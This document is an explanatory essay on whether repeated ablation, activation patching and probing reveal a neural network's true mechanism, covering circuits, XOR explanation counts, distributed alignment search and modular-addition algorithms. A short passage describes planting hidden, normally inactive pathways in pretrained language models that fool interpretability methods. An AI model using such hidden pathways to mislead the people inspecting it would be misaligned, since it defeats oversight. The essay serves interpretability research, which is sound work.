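# Does repeated ablation, patching and probing find a neural network's true mechanism?

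## The cycle of hypothesis, ablation, patching and probing, and what it would mean for it to converge

Mechanistic interpretability is the part of AI research that explains a neural network's behaviour by studying what happens inside it. Developers choose how a network learns, but nobody designs the organisation of the very large set of numbers that training produces. Researchers therefore study a network much as experimental scientists study an organism. They guess how the network produces some behaviour, test the guess by removing, replacing or reading internal signals, and revise the guess when the results disagree with it. The cycle consists of one or more rounds of this process. Its aim is to find the mechanism, meaning the internal parts that produce the behaviour and the steps they carry out.

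Much of the interest comes from AI safety. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that two networks can behave identically but compute their answers in very different ways. One might use features that hold up in new situations, while the other uses a shortcut that fails there. Researchers could tell the two apart if they had a correct account of the mechanism, but a mistaken one would give them false confidence. It therefore matters whether repeating the cycle leads to the correct account.

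### Layers, neurons, attention heads and activations

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them and passes on a new list. A neuron within a layer multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results and applies a simple rule, often replacing a negative total with zero. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input. The experiments operate on the activations, which are the numbers that neurons and other parts of the network produce, and which change from input to input.

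Most current work concerns transformers, the type of network behind ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a running list of numbers for each token, the residual stream. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between tokens, and a block of neurons (a multilayer perceptron, or MLP), which processes each token separately. Both add their output to the stream. If *h* is the stream entering a layer, then, leaving out some rescaling,

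*h*′ = *h* + Attention(*h*), and the stream leaving the layer is *h*′ + MLP(*h*′).

Because the components' outputs are added together, an experimenter can remove or replace one head's contribution and let the rest of the computation continue.

An attention head computes a query from the current token, and a key and a value from each token so far. The better the query matches a token's key, the more of that token's value the head copies to the current position.

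### Ablation

Ablation removes a component's signal by replacing its output with another value. Zero ablation uses zero, mean ablation uses the component's average output over many inputs, and resample ablation uses its output on a different input. Suppose a head outputs 4, 5 and 6 on three inputs. On the input where it outputs 4, zero ablation replaces the 4 with 0, a value that later layers never normally receive from this head. Mean ablation replaces it with 5, and resampling from the other two inputs replaces it with 5 or 6.

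These replacements test different claims. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, splits a head's output into a constant average and a part that varies with the input. Zero ablation deletes both parts, while mean ablation deletes only the varying part. If later layers depend on a constant 5 from the head, zero ablation will break the network even though the head carries no information about the input. As *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes, zero is an arbitrary value for the network, and there is no reason for it to be neutral. *Causal Scrubbing*, a method that the AI safety group Redwood Research published in 2022, uses resampling for this reason. Resampling keeps values in their usual range and removes only their connection to the current input, which is usually what the researcher wants to test.

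A drop in performance after ablation is evidence that the network needed the component on those inputs. The absence of a drop is much harder to read, and two units are enough to show why. Let both copy the input, so that a = b = x, and let the output be the larger of them, y = max(a, b). At x = 1:

- with both units intact, y = max(1, 1) = 1
- with a zeroed, y = max(0, 1) = 1
- with b zeroed, y = max(1, 0) = 1
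- with both zeroed, y = max(0, 0) = 0

Two units can together account for a network's whole output even when testing them one at a time suggests that neither matters. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) calls this overdetermination, a term from philosophy, and distinguishes it from preemption, in which a backup component takes effect only once the main one is gone. Such backups produce self-repair in language models. An experimenter can look for them by ablating a component already known to matter and checking which others start to matter. Overdetermination offers no such starting point, so the experimenter may have to search over sets of components.

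The number of ablations needed grows quickly when heads are tested in combination. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) reviews a 2019 study in which Michel and colleagues tested the 144 attention heads of the language model BERT and found that most contributed very little. Testing each head alone takes 144 ablations, but testing every pair would take 10,296, and testing every possible subset about 2 × 10⁴³. A small effect from ablating a single head could mean either that the head is useless or that another head compensates for its removal.

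### Activation patching

Activation patching copies a component's signal from a model's run on one input into its run on another, to see whether the output shifts toward that of the first run. The two inputs usually differ in a single respect, such as the name of a city, and researchers call one clean and the other corrupted. Copying from the corrupted run into the clean one is called noising, and the reverse is called denoising. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for such experiments, lists noising as a test of which components are necessary and denoising as a test of which are sufficient.

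The direction of patching can reverse whether a component appears to matter, as *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) shows with logic gates. In an OR gate, max(a, b), let both inputs be 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. Noising a gives max(0, 1) = 1, so the output doesn't change. Denoising a gives max(1, 0) = 1, which restores the clean output. The same is true of b. In an AND gate, min(a, b), noising either input destroys the answer, but denoising only one doesn't restore it. A researcher who patches in only one direction will therefore miss either components that work in parallel or components that depend on each other.

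### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read a piece of information from a network's activations. To look for sentiment, for example, the researcher records the activations at some layer while the network processes sentences labelled positive or negative, then fits a simple rule that predicts the label from those activations. High accuracy on new sentences shows that the information is present at that layer, but not that the network uses it, since it may have no effect on later layers. The probe may also have picked up something that only correlates with sentiment, and a very flexible probe can find patterns in noise.

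Two methods partly address the limits of probing. In control tasks, which Hewitt and Liang introduced in 2019, the researcher trains a second probe on random labels and subtracts its accuracy from the original probe's, to see how much of the original's success comes from its own capacity. Amnesic probing intervenes on the network's activations. If the probe reads along a direction *w* in the activations *h*, the researcher replaces *h* with *h* − (*h*·*w* / ‖*w*‖²)*w*, which erases everything along that direction, and checks whether the output changes. A change suggests that the network was using the information, provided that the erasure removed nothing else. Barez and colleagues warn that if the output doesn't change, the network may still hold a redundant copy, as in the two-unit problem.

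### Circuits and the tests they have to pass

Researchers usually state an explanation as a circuit, a subset of the network's components and connections said to carry out the behaviour. Faithfulness is how closely the circuit reproduces the whole network's outputs when researchers ablate everything outside it. A circuit is minimal if it passes a faithfulness test and no smaller part of it does.

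In practice the scores are rarely perfect. Barez and colleagues say that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80% of the behaviour. The scores also depend on the kind of ablation. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) first removed the components that its method had picked out as important for a prediction, and the three replacement values gave results within seven points of each other. It then kept only those components and replaced everything else. The prediction survived in 33% of cases with zeros and in 3% with resampled values. The 33% figure is less informative because some components outside the circuit work against the network's answer. Zeroing removes their effect too, so the answer can come out stronger than in the intact network.

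A circuit locates a behaviour within a network. To test a claim about what the circuit's parts compute, researchers compare the network with a proposed algorithm. Suppose the algorithm adds three numbers, p, q and r, by first computing s = p + q and then s + r. If it runs on (1, 2, 3) but s is replaced with its value from (4, 5, 6), it outputs 9 + 3 = 12. Researchers then run the network on (1, 2, 3), replace the activations that supposedly hold s with those from (4, 5, 6), and check whether the network also outputs 12. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such replacements for which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

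### One recorded cycle: induction heads

Redwood Research documented the cycle in unusual detail. Its method, causal scrubbing, treats a hypothesis as a list of swaps between inputs that should preserve the network's performance. A signal that supposedly plays no role can take its value from any other input, while a signal that supposedly represents a feature can take its value from any input that shares the feature. The method makes all these swaps together and measures how much of the network's performance remains.

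The team applied this to induction heads in a two-layer transformer with eight heads per layer and no MLPs. Induction heads are attention heads that continue a repeated sequence. If "Dursley" has appeared as the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley", an induction head at a later "urs" attends to the earlier "ley" and predicts it again. On the standard account, a head in the first layer copies each token's identity to the next position, so the position of "ley" also holds information about "urs". The induction head's keys come from this previous-token head, and its queries and values come directly from the tokens.

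The intact network had a loss (its average prediction error) of 0.160 on text where induction tends to help. Feeding the induction heads a different text raised the loss to 0.213. The researchers scored each hypothesis by the fraction of this 0.053 gap that it closed. If L is the loss after scrubbing, the score is (0.213 − L) / 0.053. The scores below come from the team's detailed write-up, *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*.

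| Information that could reach the induction heads | Queries | Keys | Values | All at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Also the average attention of all first-layer heads to the current and previous token | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Also the last three tokens, for queries and keys | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Also the full output of the previous-token head and of heads that attend to repeats of the current token | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
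| The three-token version, with the repeat-attending heads simplified | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
| Also a rule for when the previous-token head looks elsewhere | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

The first hypothesis recovered 35% of the performance and the refined one 86%, or 89% with the added rule. The loss fell from about 0.194 to about 0.167. Letting several heads through unsimplified had raised the score to 91%, but it left unexplained what those heads did, so the team chose a more specific hypothesis that scored 86%. They could not have made this choice by score alone, because the empty claim that everything in the network matters permits no exchanges and scores 100%.

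A high score would not have proved a hypothesis correct either. If two features always occur together in the data, causal scrubbing cannot distinguish a detector of one from a detector of the other. A hypothesis that leaves out components working against the answer can also look more complete than it is. A few months after publication, one of the authors admitted to not really knowing what the percentages meant, such as whether a middling score indicated a mostly correct account with minor gaps or one that was basically wrong. Buck Shlegeris, also an author, later called the work's core contribution a set of negative results, which had led the group to abandon interpretability. This cycle produced better hypotheses but stopped before any of them was shown to be final.

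### What convergence can mean

People use "convergence" to mean that researchers come to agree, that predictions keep improving, that a single explanation survives the tests, or that the surviving explanation is correct. Any of the first three can happen without the fourth.

Agreement among researchers is the weakest evidence of convergence. When Redwood's team described its first experiment to some of the people who wrote the 2022 paper that popularised the standard account, these people guessed the score roughly correctly. The account was widely repeated, yet people who had helped to spread it expected it to miss much of the effect.

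The rise from 35% to 86% is a real gain in prediction, but several different explanations may account for it. In the two-unit network, keeping only a and zeroing b gives y = 1, and so does keeping only b. Both one-unit circuits are perfectly faithful and minimal. This is a failure of identifiability, which requires that only one explanation pass the tests in use. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found the same failure on a far larger scale in small trained networks. Philosophers of science call it underdetermination when the available evidence fits two or more incompatible explanations.

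The only hypothesis left after testing can still be wrong if the correct one was never considered. Suppose researchers consider only the hypothesis that unit a alone produces y, and test it only by zeroing everything else. The hypothesis will pass every round. Zeroing a in the intact network would refute it, because the output would stay at 1 instead of falling to 0 as the hypothesis predicts, but repeating the original test never will. In the strict sense, then, the cycle converges when it settles on one account that further rounds do not overturn, whether or not that account is correct.

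### What a true mechanism can mean

"True mechanism" is also ambiguous. It can mean the exact weights, which anyone with a copy of the network already has and can use to reproduce every output. But a list of billions of numbers doesn't help a person understand how the behaviour comes about. The open question is about a simplified description, which could be a circuit (the parts that produce the behaviour) or an algorithm (the steps those parts carry out, at a chosen level of detail).

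A simplified description leaves things out by design, so we can judge whether it is true only after specifying which inputs it should cover, how much error is acceptable and how detailed it should be. Two descriptions at different levels of detail need not conflict. For example, we could describe a network as recognising rectangles by checking for four right angles, and also trace how particular neurons detect an edge. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible only if both address the same behaviour with the same kind of simplification but give different algorithms, or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

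They also consider the view that an explanation need not be unique as long as it lets people predict and control the network. In the two-unit network, either one-unit circuit predicts every output of the intact network, but neither is enough to control it. If an engineer deletes unit a to switch the behaviour off, y stays at 1.

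## A network small enough to list every explanation

In a large network, nobody can check every explanation, so a researcher who finds one that passes the tests cannot know how many others would also pass. Méloux and colleagues avoided this problem by training networks so small that a computer could list the candidates. Their main example computes XOR ("exclusive or"), which takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 when exactly one of them is 1. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each and 18 connections. There are 2¹⁸ = 262,144 ways to choose which connections to keep and which to delete, few enough for a computer to try them all.

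Simpler logic gates can produce XOR in several ways. One is to check that at least one input is 1 (OR) and that the inputs are not both 1 (the negation of AND). Another is to check for either "A but not B" or "B but not A". Both methods give the same outputs, so only the network's internal activations could show which one it uses.

### Starting from the circuit or from the algorithm

Méloux and colleagues divide interpretability methods into two strategies. *Where-then-what* methods first look for a circuit that reproduces the behaviour by itself, then work out what each of its neurons computes. *What-then-where* methods start with a guessed algorithm, then look for the neurons that hold its intermediate values. An even smaller XOR network shows how their tests differ. It has two hidden neurons, u = max(0, A + B) and v = max(0, A + B − 0.5), and its output is 3u − 4v.

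| A + B | u | v | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |

In the where-then-what strategy, an interpretation has to be a consistent mapping from each neuron's activations to the values of a logic gate. The mapping is consistent if running the network and then translating gives the same result as translating first and then applying the gates. Suppose we count u as 1 whenever it is above zero, which makes it OR, and count v as 1 only when it reaches 1.5, which makes it AND. The output is 1 exactly when OR is 1 and AND is 0, so this mapping is consistent. Swapping the cutoffs, so that u is AND and v is OR, also gives a consistent mapping.

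The what-then-where strategy uses interchange intervention accuracy, which does separate these two readings. For example, we can run the network on (0, 0) but set u to 1, its value on (1, 0). The output becomes 3 × 1 − 4 × 0 = 3, which counts as 1 if the threshold is 0.5. If u is OR and v is AND, the algorithm also outputs 1, because OR has changed to 1 and AND is still 0. If u is AND and v is OR, the algorithm outputs 0, because OR is still 0. Each of the two runs has four possible inputs, so there are 16 such swaps. The reading with u as OR matches the network on all 16, an accuracy of 100%, while the one with u as AND matches on 6, or 37.5%. Swapping v instead of u gives the same two scores.

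### What the enumeration found

For the circuit-first search, Méloux and colleagues ran each circuit without the rest of the network, which amounts to zero ablation. In their example network, 85 different circuits computed XOR perfectly. These circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, for a total of 45,543. For the algorithm-first search, they tried two candidate algorithms and looked for mappings from each one to sets of neurons that gave an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%. They found 159 mappings, with some for each algorithm, after leaving out any mapping that another valid one extends. They call the remaining mappings minimal. In total, 45,702 explanations passed, and most were incompatible with one another.

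These counts somewhat overstate the disagreement, as the full listings for another of the paper's XOR networks show. One circuit in that network has 24 interpretations. In half of them, one first-layer neuron is the negation of AND and its neighbour is the negation of OR. In the other half, the two are swapped, as with u and v above. Several interpretations differ only in what the output neuron would do with a combination of values that no input produces. An interchange intervention could create that combination and rule some of them out.

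The algorithm-first results for the same network also contain near-duplicates. Four of 56 formulas for XOR passed, and they form two pairs. The formulas in each pair differ only in whether we call a neuron's high value 1 or 0, and De Morgan's law, a rule for rewriting negated formulas, turns one into the other. That leaves two algorithms, which are the same except that one adds a redundant check at the end. It is harder to settle where the algorithm is located in the network, because either of two first-layer neurons could hold the value of OR.

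Repeating these tests would not reduce the number of explanations. The researchers had already run every circuit and every swap, and the weights do not change between rounds, so every explanation that passed once would pass again. In a large network, researchers can only sample the possible swaps, so further rounds can eliminate an explanation that fails on an untried swap. Eliminating an explanation that would pass on every swap takes a different kind of test.

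One option is to prefer the smallest circuit. Méloux and colleagues doubt this would be enough, since it is hard to see why one extra neuron should disqualify an entirely different explanation, and in their experiments simplicity didn't narrow the explanations to one. They see more promise in requiring an explanation to account for the parts it leaves out. For example, in the earlier network y = max(a, b), requiring that deleting a circuit stops the behaviour would rule out both one-unit circuits and leave only the pair. Méloux and colleagues did not count how many of their 45,702 explanations would meet such a requirement.

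### Whether larger networks have fewer explanations

Toy networks may be misleading, because an XOR network has one simple task and spare neurons, while a language model has to fit a huge number of tasks into its weights. Méloux and colleagues varied network size and the number of tasks, and the two had opposite effects.

Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. The circuit-first figures are lower bounds, because the search covered only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one minimal mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

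Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, presumably because it left less spare capacity. The decline stopped at about four gates. Training to a much lower error slightly reduced the number of algorithms that fit. Adding noise to the inputs cut the average number of circuits from 52 to 29 but raised the total number of interpretations from 107,000 to 285,000.

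A language model is much larger than these networks and performs many more tasks, so the experiments don't show which effect would be stronger. The researchers also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and studied its last few layers separately. They found 3,209 valid circuits in those layers alone. Any valid circuit in the earlier layers could continue into each of them, so the whole network has either no valid circuit or at least 3,209. But they had made the final layers only three neurons wide, so the result mostly shows that a small network inside a larger one has the same problem.

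Later work has looked at real language models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) studied models with up to 1.4 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of open language models built for research. Its results suggest that non-uniqueness persists in these models. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) measured non-uniqueness directly in pretrained models from three families.

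### Whether an explanation has to be unique

The pragmatic view, which accepts several explanations if each is useful for prediction and control, has a precedent in physics. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics describe the world in different terms but predict the same result for every experiment, so physicists can use whichever is more convenient.

Explanations of neural networks often lack that guarantee. Both readings of u and v predict every output of the intact network, but the one with u as AND mispredicts the results of 10 of the 16 swaps. Anyone who relied on it to edit the network would often get an unexpected result. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) found that alternative circuits for the same behaviour were not functionally interchangeable. The pragmatic reply works only for explanations that make the same prediction for every intervention someone might want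 to make, and checking that requires tests beyond those the explanations have already passed.

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) instead compares whole families of circuits. It treats two interpretations as equivalent if the circuits that could implement them are approximately equivalent. This should merge explanations that differ only in notation, such as the De Morgan pairs, but real disagreements remain.

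### Searching for an algorithm in a larger network

A larger network often spreads a value over many neurons, so testing sets of neurons one by one is impractical. The value may instead correspond to a direction, a weighted combination of activations. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which finds the direction by training.

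The researcher picks an algorithm, one of its intermediate values and a layer of the network, and starts with an arbitrary direction *v* of length 1. For a base input with activations *h* and a source input with activations *h*ₛ, the method changes only the part of *h* that lies along *v*:

*h*′ = *h* + (*v*·*h*ₛ − *v*·*h*)*v*.

It then adjusts *v* to bring the network's output closer to what the algorithm would give after the same swap. After many such steps, the researcher measures interchange intervention accuracy on new examples. The method can also learn several directions at once.

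In its first tests, DAS found perfect alignments in two networks, one judging whether pairs of objects were equal and one judging whether one word implies another. In the second network, however, the supposed representation of "implies" turned out to break down into representations of the individual words. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) extended DAS to the language model Alpaca by having DAS also learn how many directions it needs.

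### Whether patching can switch on dormant pathways

DAS trains the direction to produce the expected output, so it might find a way to change the network's answer that the network never uses. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, gave an example. A network copies its input x to its output through three hidden units with activations (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero, so the paper calls it dormant. Only the third carries x to the output.

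We can now patch from an input of 5 into a run on 1 along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which mixes the first two units. The activations change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This matches the network's output for an input of 5, even though the patch doesn't change the third unit. The patch transfers information about the input from the first unit to the second, which is normally inactive.

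The team found a similar pattern in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. They gave it sentences that introduce Mary and John and stop just as John is giving something to someone, so the right next word is "Mary". They used DAS to look for a direction that encodes which name comes first, both in the residual stream and in an MLP layer that earlier work had found to contribute little. The scores below show how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. At 100% the model favours neither name on average, and above 100% it favours the wrong one.

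| What the patch replaced | MLP layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All activations at that place | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP layer, most of the effect vanished when Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the direction that cannot affect the output. Patching the whole layer slightly strengthened the right answer. They also found an effective direction after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers. In the residual stream, the effect survived the same checks, so they accepted that direction as real. They concluded that subspace patching can work but needs more evidence than a change in the output.

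In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) first objected that the test also rejects good explanations. Everyone agrees that the third unit carries the signal in the three-unit network. But part of its direction, (0, 0, 1), cannot affect the output, because raising the third unit by 2 while lowering the second by 1 leaves the output unchanged. With that part removed, the patch has only a fifth of its effect, raising the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, so the proposed test would classify the correct explanation as an illusion.

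Wu and colleagues also thought the evidence from GPT-2 was weak. The direction in the MLP layer changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they read as a failure to find anything, since DAS had reached about 85% on Alpaca. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that a single component can matter without flipping the answer, because several components may contribute to the same signal. In a further experiment, on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, they trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues said that this invites overfitting, and they seem right. If a dormant pathway turned up in a real model, they would call it evidence of "latent causal structure" and not an illusion. Atticus Geiger, who co-wrote the reply, is also a co-author of the version that Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) published under the same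 title.

The two sides partly disagree about what an explanation is for. A dormant pathway doesn't belong in an explanation of how the network normally reaches its answer, but it may be useful in one meant to show how to control the network.

In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) compare each learned direction with a patch that needs no training and copies all the activations at the same place. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. A direction can therefore have a larger effect than the full patch only if the remaining activations push the output the other way. In GPT-2's MLP layer, where the direction scored 46.7% and the whole layer −8%, the rest would account for about −55 percentage points.

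Much of this excess arises because DAS is usually trained to find a direction that changes the output as much as possible. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained directions to match the effect of the full patch, most of the excess disappeared. At 4,300 of the 4,630 places they examined where the full patch had no clear effect, standard DAS found a direction that had one, though the effect was usually weak. Comparing a direction with the full patch is an imperfect way to detect dormant pathways. In the three-unit network, the misleading direction and the full patch both give exactly 5, while the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues accepted has a larger effect than its full patch.

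*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) tested the worry more directly by planting hidden pathways in pretrained language models. The pathways stayed inactive on every ordinary test prompt, so the models behaved as before. On a task involving gender, 81% to 100% of DAS's successes relied mainly on the planted pathways. In GPT-2, a penalty for pushing later activations outside their normal range cut that share from nearly all to under 5%. DAS will clearly use a dormant pathway if one is available, but we can't learn from planted pathways how common natural ones are.

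### When almost any algorithm fits

DAS looks only for directions, or flat subspaces made up of several directions. This assumes that networks store values linearly, and some small networks do not. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) removes the restriction by allowing the alignment map, the function that translates activations into the algorithm's variables and back, to be any reversible function. The paper proves that any algorithm that solves a task then fits any network that solves it, with perfect interchange intervention accuracy.

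The theorem has five assumptions:

- the possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are
- different inputs produce different activations in every layer
- every layer has some setting that produces each possible output
- the network has enough room to hold the algorithm's steps in order
- the network solves the task

Since each set of activations identifies its input, a sufficiently flexible map can act as a lookup table. It can identify the inputs involved in a swap, compute the algorithm's answer and select activations that produce that answer. The map then performs the computation that the explanation attributes to the network.

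The theorem shows only that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to learn one. On the name-completion task, flexible maps reached 100% accuracy on Pythia models with random weights, which could not do the task. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only on the fully trained model, and their scores rose roughly as the model's ability improved. This makes linear maps look more trustworthy, but Sutter and colleagues could not justify this formally. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy, which suggests that they too can learn part of the task.

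Testing on unfamiliar examples removes some of the false fits. The flexible maps scored poorly when the test sentences used different names from the training sentences. But when the names had appeared in training, the maps worked on new sentences even in untrained models. Success on held-out data is therefore not enough unless those data differ from the training data in the right way.

There is also no safe level of flexibility to choose in advance. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reported no known case of a non-linear representation being shown to play the role of a variable in an algorithm in a pretrained large language model, which gives some support to linear maps. But *Parasite Features* (2026) found that some linear maps can also connect unrelated features to imitate a variable, for example by making the gender of a sentence's subject appear to control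 whether the verb is singular or plural. Stricter maps, limited to rotations, failed to recover meaningful representations on tasks that needed more flexibility.

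## Networks trained on modular addition and permutations: successive explanations and a proof-based test

The XOR networks were small enough for a computer to try every explanation. That soon becomes impossible as networks grow, but researchers can still run a network on every possible input if the task is simple enough. The best-studied example is modular addition, in which totals start again from 0 when they reach a fixed number p. With p = 7, 3 + 5 = 1. Since 2023, several groups have studied networks trained on modular addition or the related task of combining permutations, and have repeatedly revised one another's explanations.

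### Addition by rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network first memorised its training pairs and did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%, a delayed improvement called grokking.

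Nanda and colleagues concluded from the weights that the trained network adds numbers by rotating around a circle. It turns a into the coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa) of a point on a circle, where w = 2πk/p, and does the same for b. The frequency k is a whole number that sets how far apart consecutive numbers lie. The network then combines the two points into one whose angle is the sum of theirs, using identities such as

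cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).

Finally, it gives each possible answer c a score of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.

Take p = 7, a = 3, b = 5 and k = 1. The seven numbers lie 51.4° apart, so 3 is at 154.3° and 5 is at 257.1°. The angles add up to 411.4°, a full turn plus 51.4°, which is the position of 1. The answer c = 1 therefore scores 1, and its nearest rivals, 0 and 2, score about 0.62. The network repeats the calculation at several frequencies and adds the scores. In this example, the rivals that do well at one frequency do badly at another:

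| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| k = 2 | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 |
| k = 3 | −0.90 | 1 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.22 | 0.62 |
| Sum | −0.5 | 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

A larger modulus makes the extra frequencies more important. With p = 113 and only the frequency k = 1, the correct answer scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.998, so a little noise could change the result. The network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), which with equal weights would give the correct answer a score of 5 and its neighbours about −2.

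### Measurements and ablations behind the account

Nanda and colleagues first looked for these frequencies in the weights. The weights that turn neuron activations into scores consisted almost entirely of ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. The predicted waves in a + b explained 93% to 98% of the variance in the activations along those directions. A weighted sum of the five cosines explained 95% of the variance in the final scores. Of the 512 neurons, 433 each largely followed a single frequency.

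They then intervened on the network and measured its loss:

| Intervention | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the 433 neurons with single-frequency formulas | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the ten predicted directions in the neurons' activations | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Delete those ten directions | 5.27 |
| Delete everything except the five frequencies from the scores | 0.7 × 10⁻⁷ |

Guessing at random would give a loss of 4.73, so the network was useless without the ten directions. Deleting any one of the five frequencies also clearly harmed performance. Deleting everything the account leaves out lowered the loss, which suggests that the deleted parts were mostly noise. But a lower loss does not mean a closer match to the network, and 5% of the variance in the scores remained unexplained.

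The account also helped to explain grokking. Nanda and colleagues tracked the five frequencies through training and found that the circuit formed between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, while accuracy on new pairs was still low. That accuracy jumped only when weight decay, a penalty on large weights, removed the memorised answers. They found broadly the same algorithm in networks with other depths and prime moduli. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same trigonometric addition in a diffusion model, a type of network that generates images. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) used the account as a case study for formal criteria that explanations should meet.

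### Clocks and pizzas

Two networks can place their inputs on the same circles and still combine them differently. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) compared two small transformers trained to add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, and the other always gave every token the same attention weight. Both arranged the numbers in circles, but only the network with ordinary attention behaved as the rotation account predicts. Zhong and colleagues called the rotation algorithm the clock.

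The clock has to multiply cos(wa) by cos(wb). Attention makes this easy because the weight a head gives to a token can depend on one number, while the value it copies can depend on the other. A network with fixed attention must rely on addition and neurons that replace negative inputs with zero. Zhong and colleagues found that such a network averages the two points. The midpoint lies on a line through the centre, and all pairs with the same sum share that line, so the lines divide the disc into slices like a pizza's.

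The angle of the midpoint is only half of w(a + b), or half plus a half-turn. The network doubles it with absolute values, which pairs of neurons can produce, since |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly cos 2t. The resulting score is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. With p = 7 and k = 1, these four sums all have the answer 1, but the pizza gives that answer very different scores:

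| Sum | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| 4 + 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 + 1 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 3 + 5 | 1 | 0.62 |
| 2 + 6 | 1 | 0.22 |

Zhong and colleagues used this difference to tell the algorithms apart. They measured the fraction of the variation in the correct answer's score that remained among pairs of inputs the same distance apart. This fraction was 0.17 for the network with fixed attention and 0.85 for the one with ordinary attention. They also nudged each input's position and compared the effects on the scores. In a network that uses only the average of the two inputs, nudging either one should have the same effect. The similarity between the effects was 99% with fixed attention and 33% with ordinary attention.

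They also removed all but one circle from the inputs of the fixed-attention network. The network then failed completely at certain distances between a and b, as the pizza formula predicts for points on nearly opposite sides of the circle. With single circles isolated, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the scores, but the clock formula still explained about 75%. A researcher who had tried only the clock formula might have thought it was mostly correct.

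Zhong and colleagues then trained many networks with attention that was partly fixed and partly free. As the share of free attention increased, networks switched from pizza to clock, and wider networks switched at a larger share. Some may have used a clock on one circle and a pizza on another. Most fitted neither description cleanly. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that solved the task met the paper's strict test for circular inputs, and only 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers did. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve, and Zhong and colleagues left those algorithms for later work.

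### One abstract algorithm

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that clocks and pizzas are versions of one algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The theorem lets us identify a number from its remainders. Suppose a number from 0 to 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder narrows the options to 3, 10, 17 and so on, and the second to 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is in both lists, so the number is 10. Each list is a coset, which here means a set of numbers that share a remainder.

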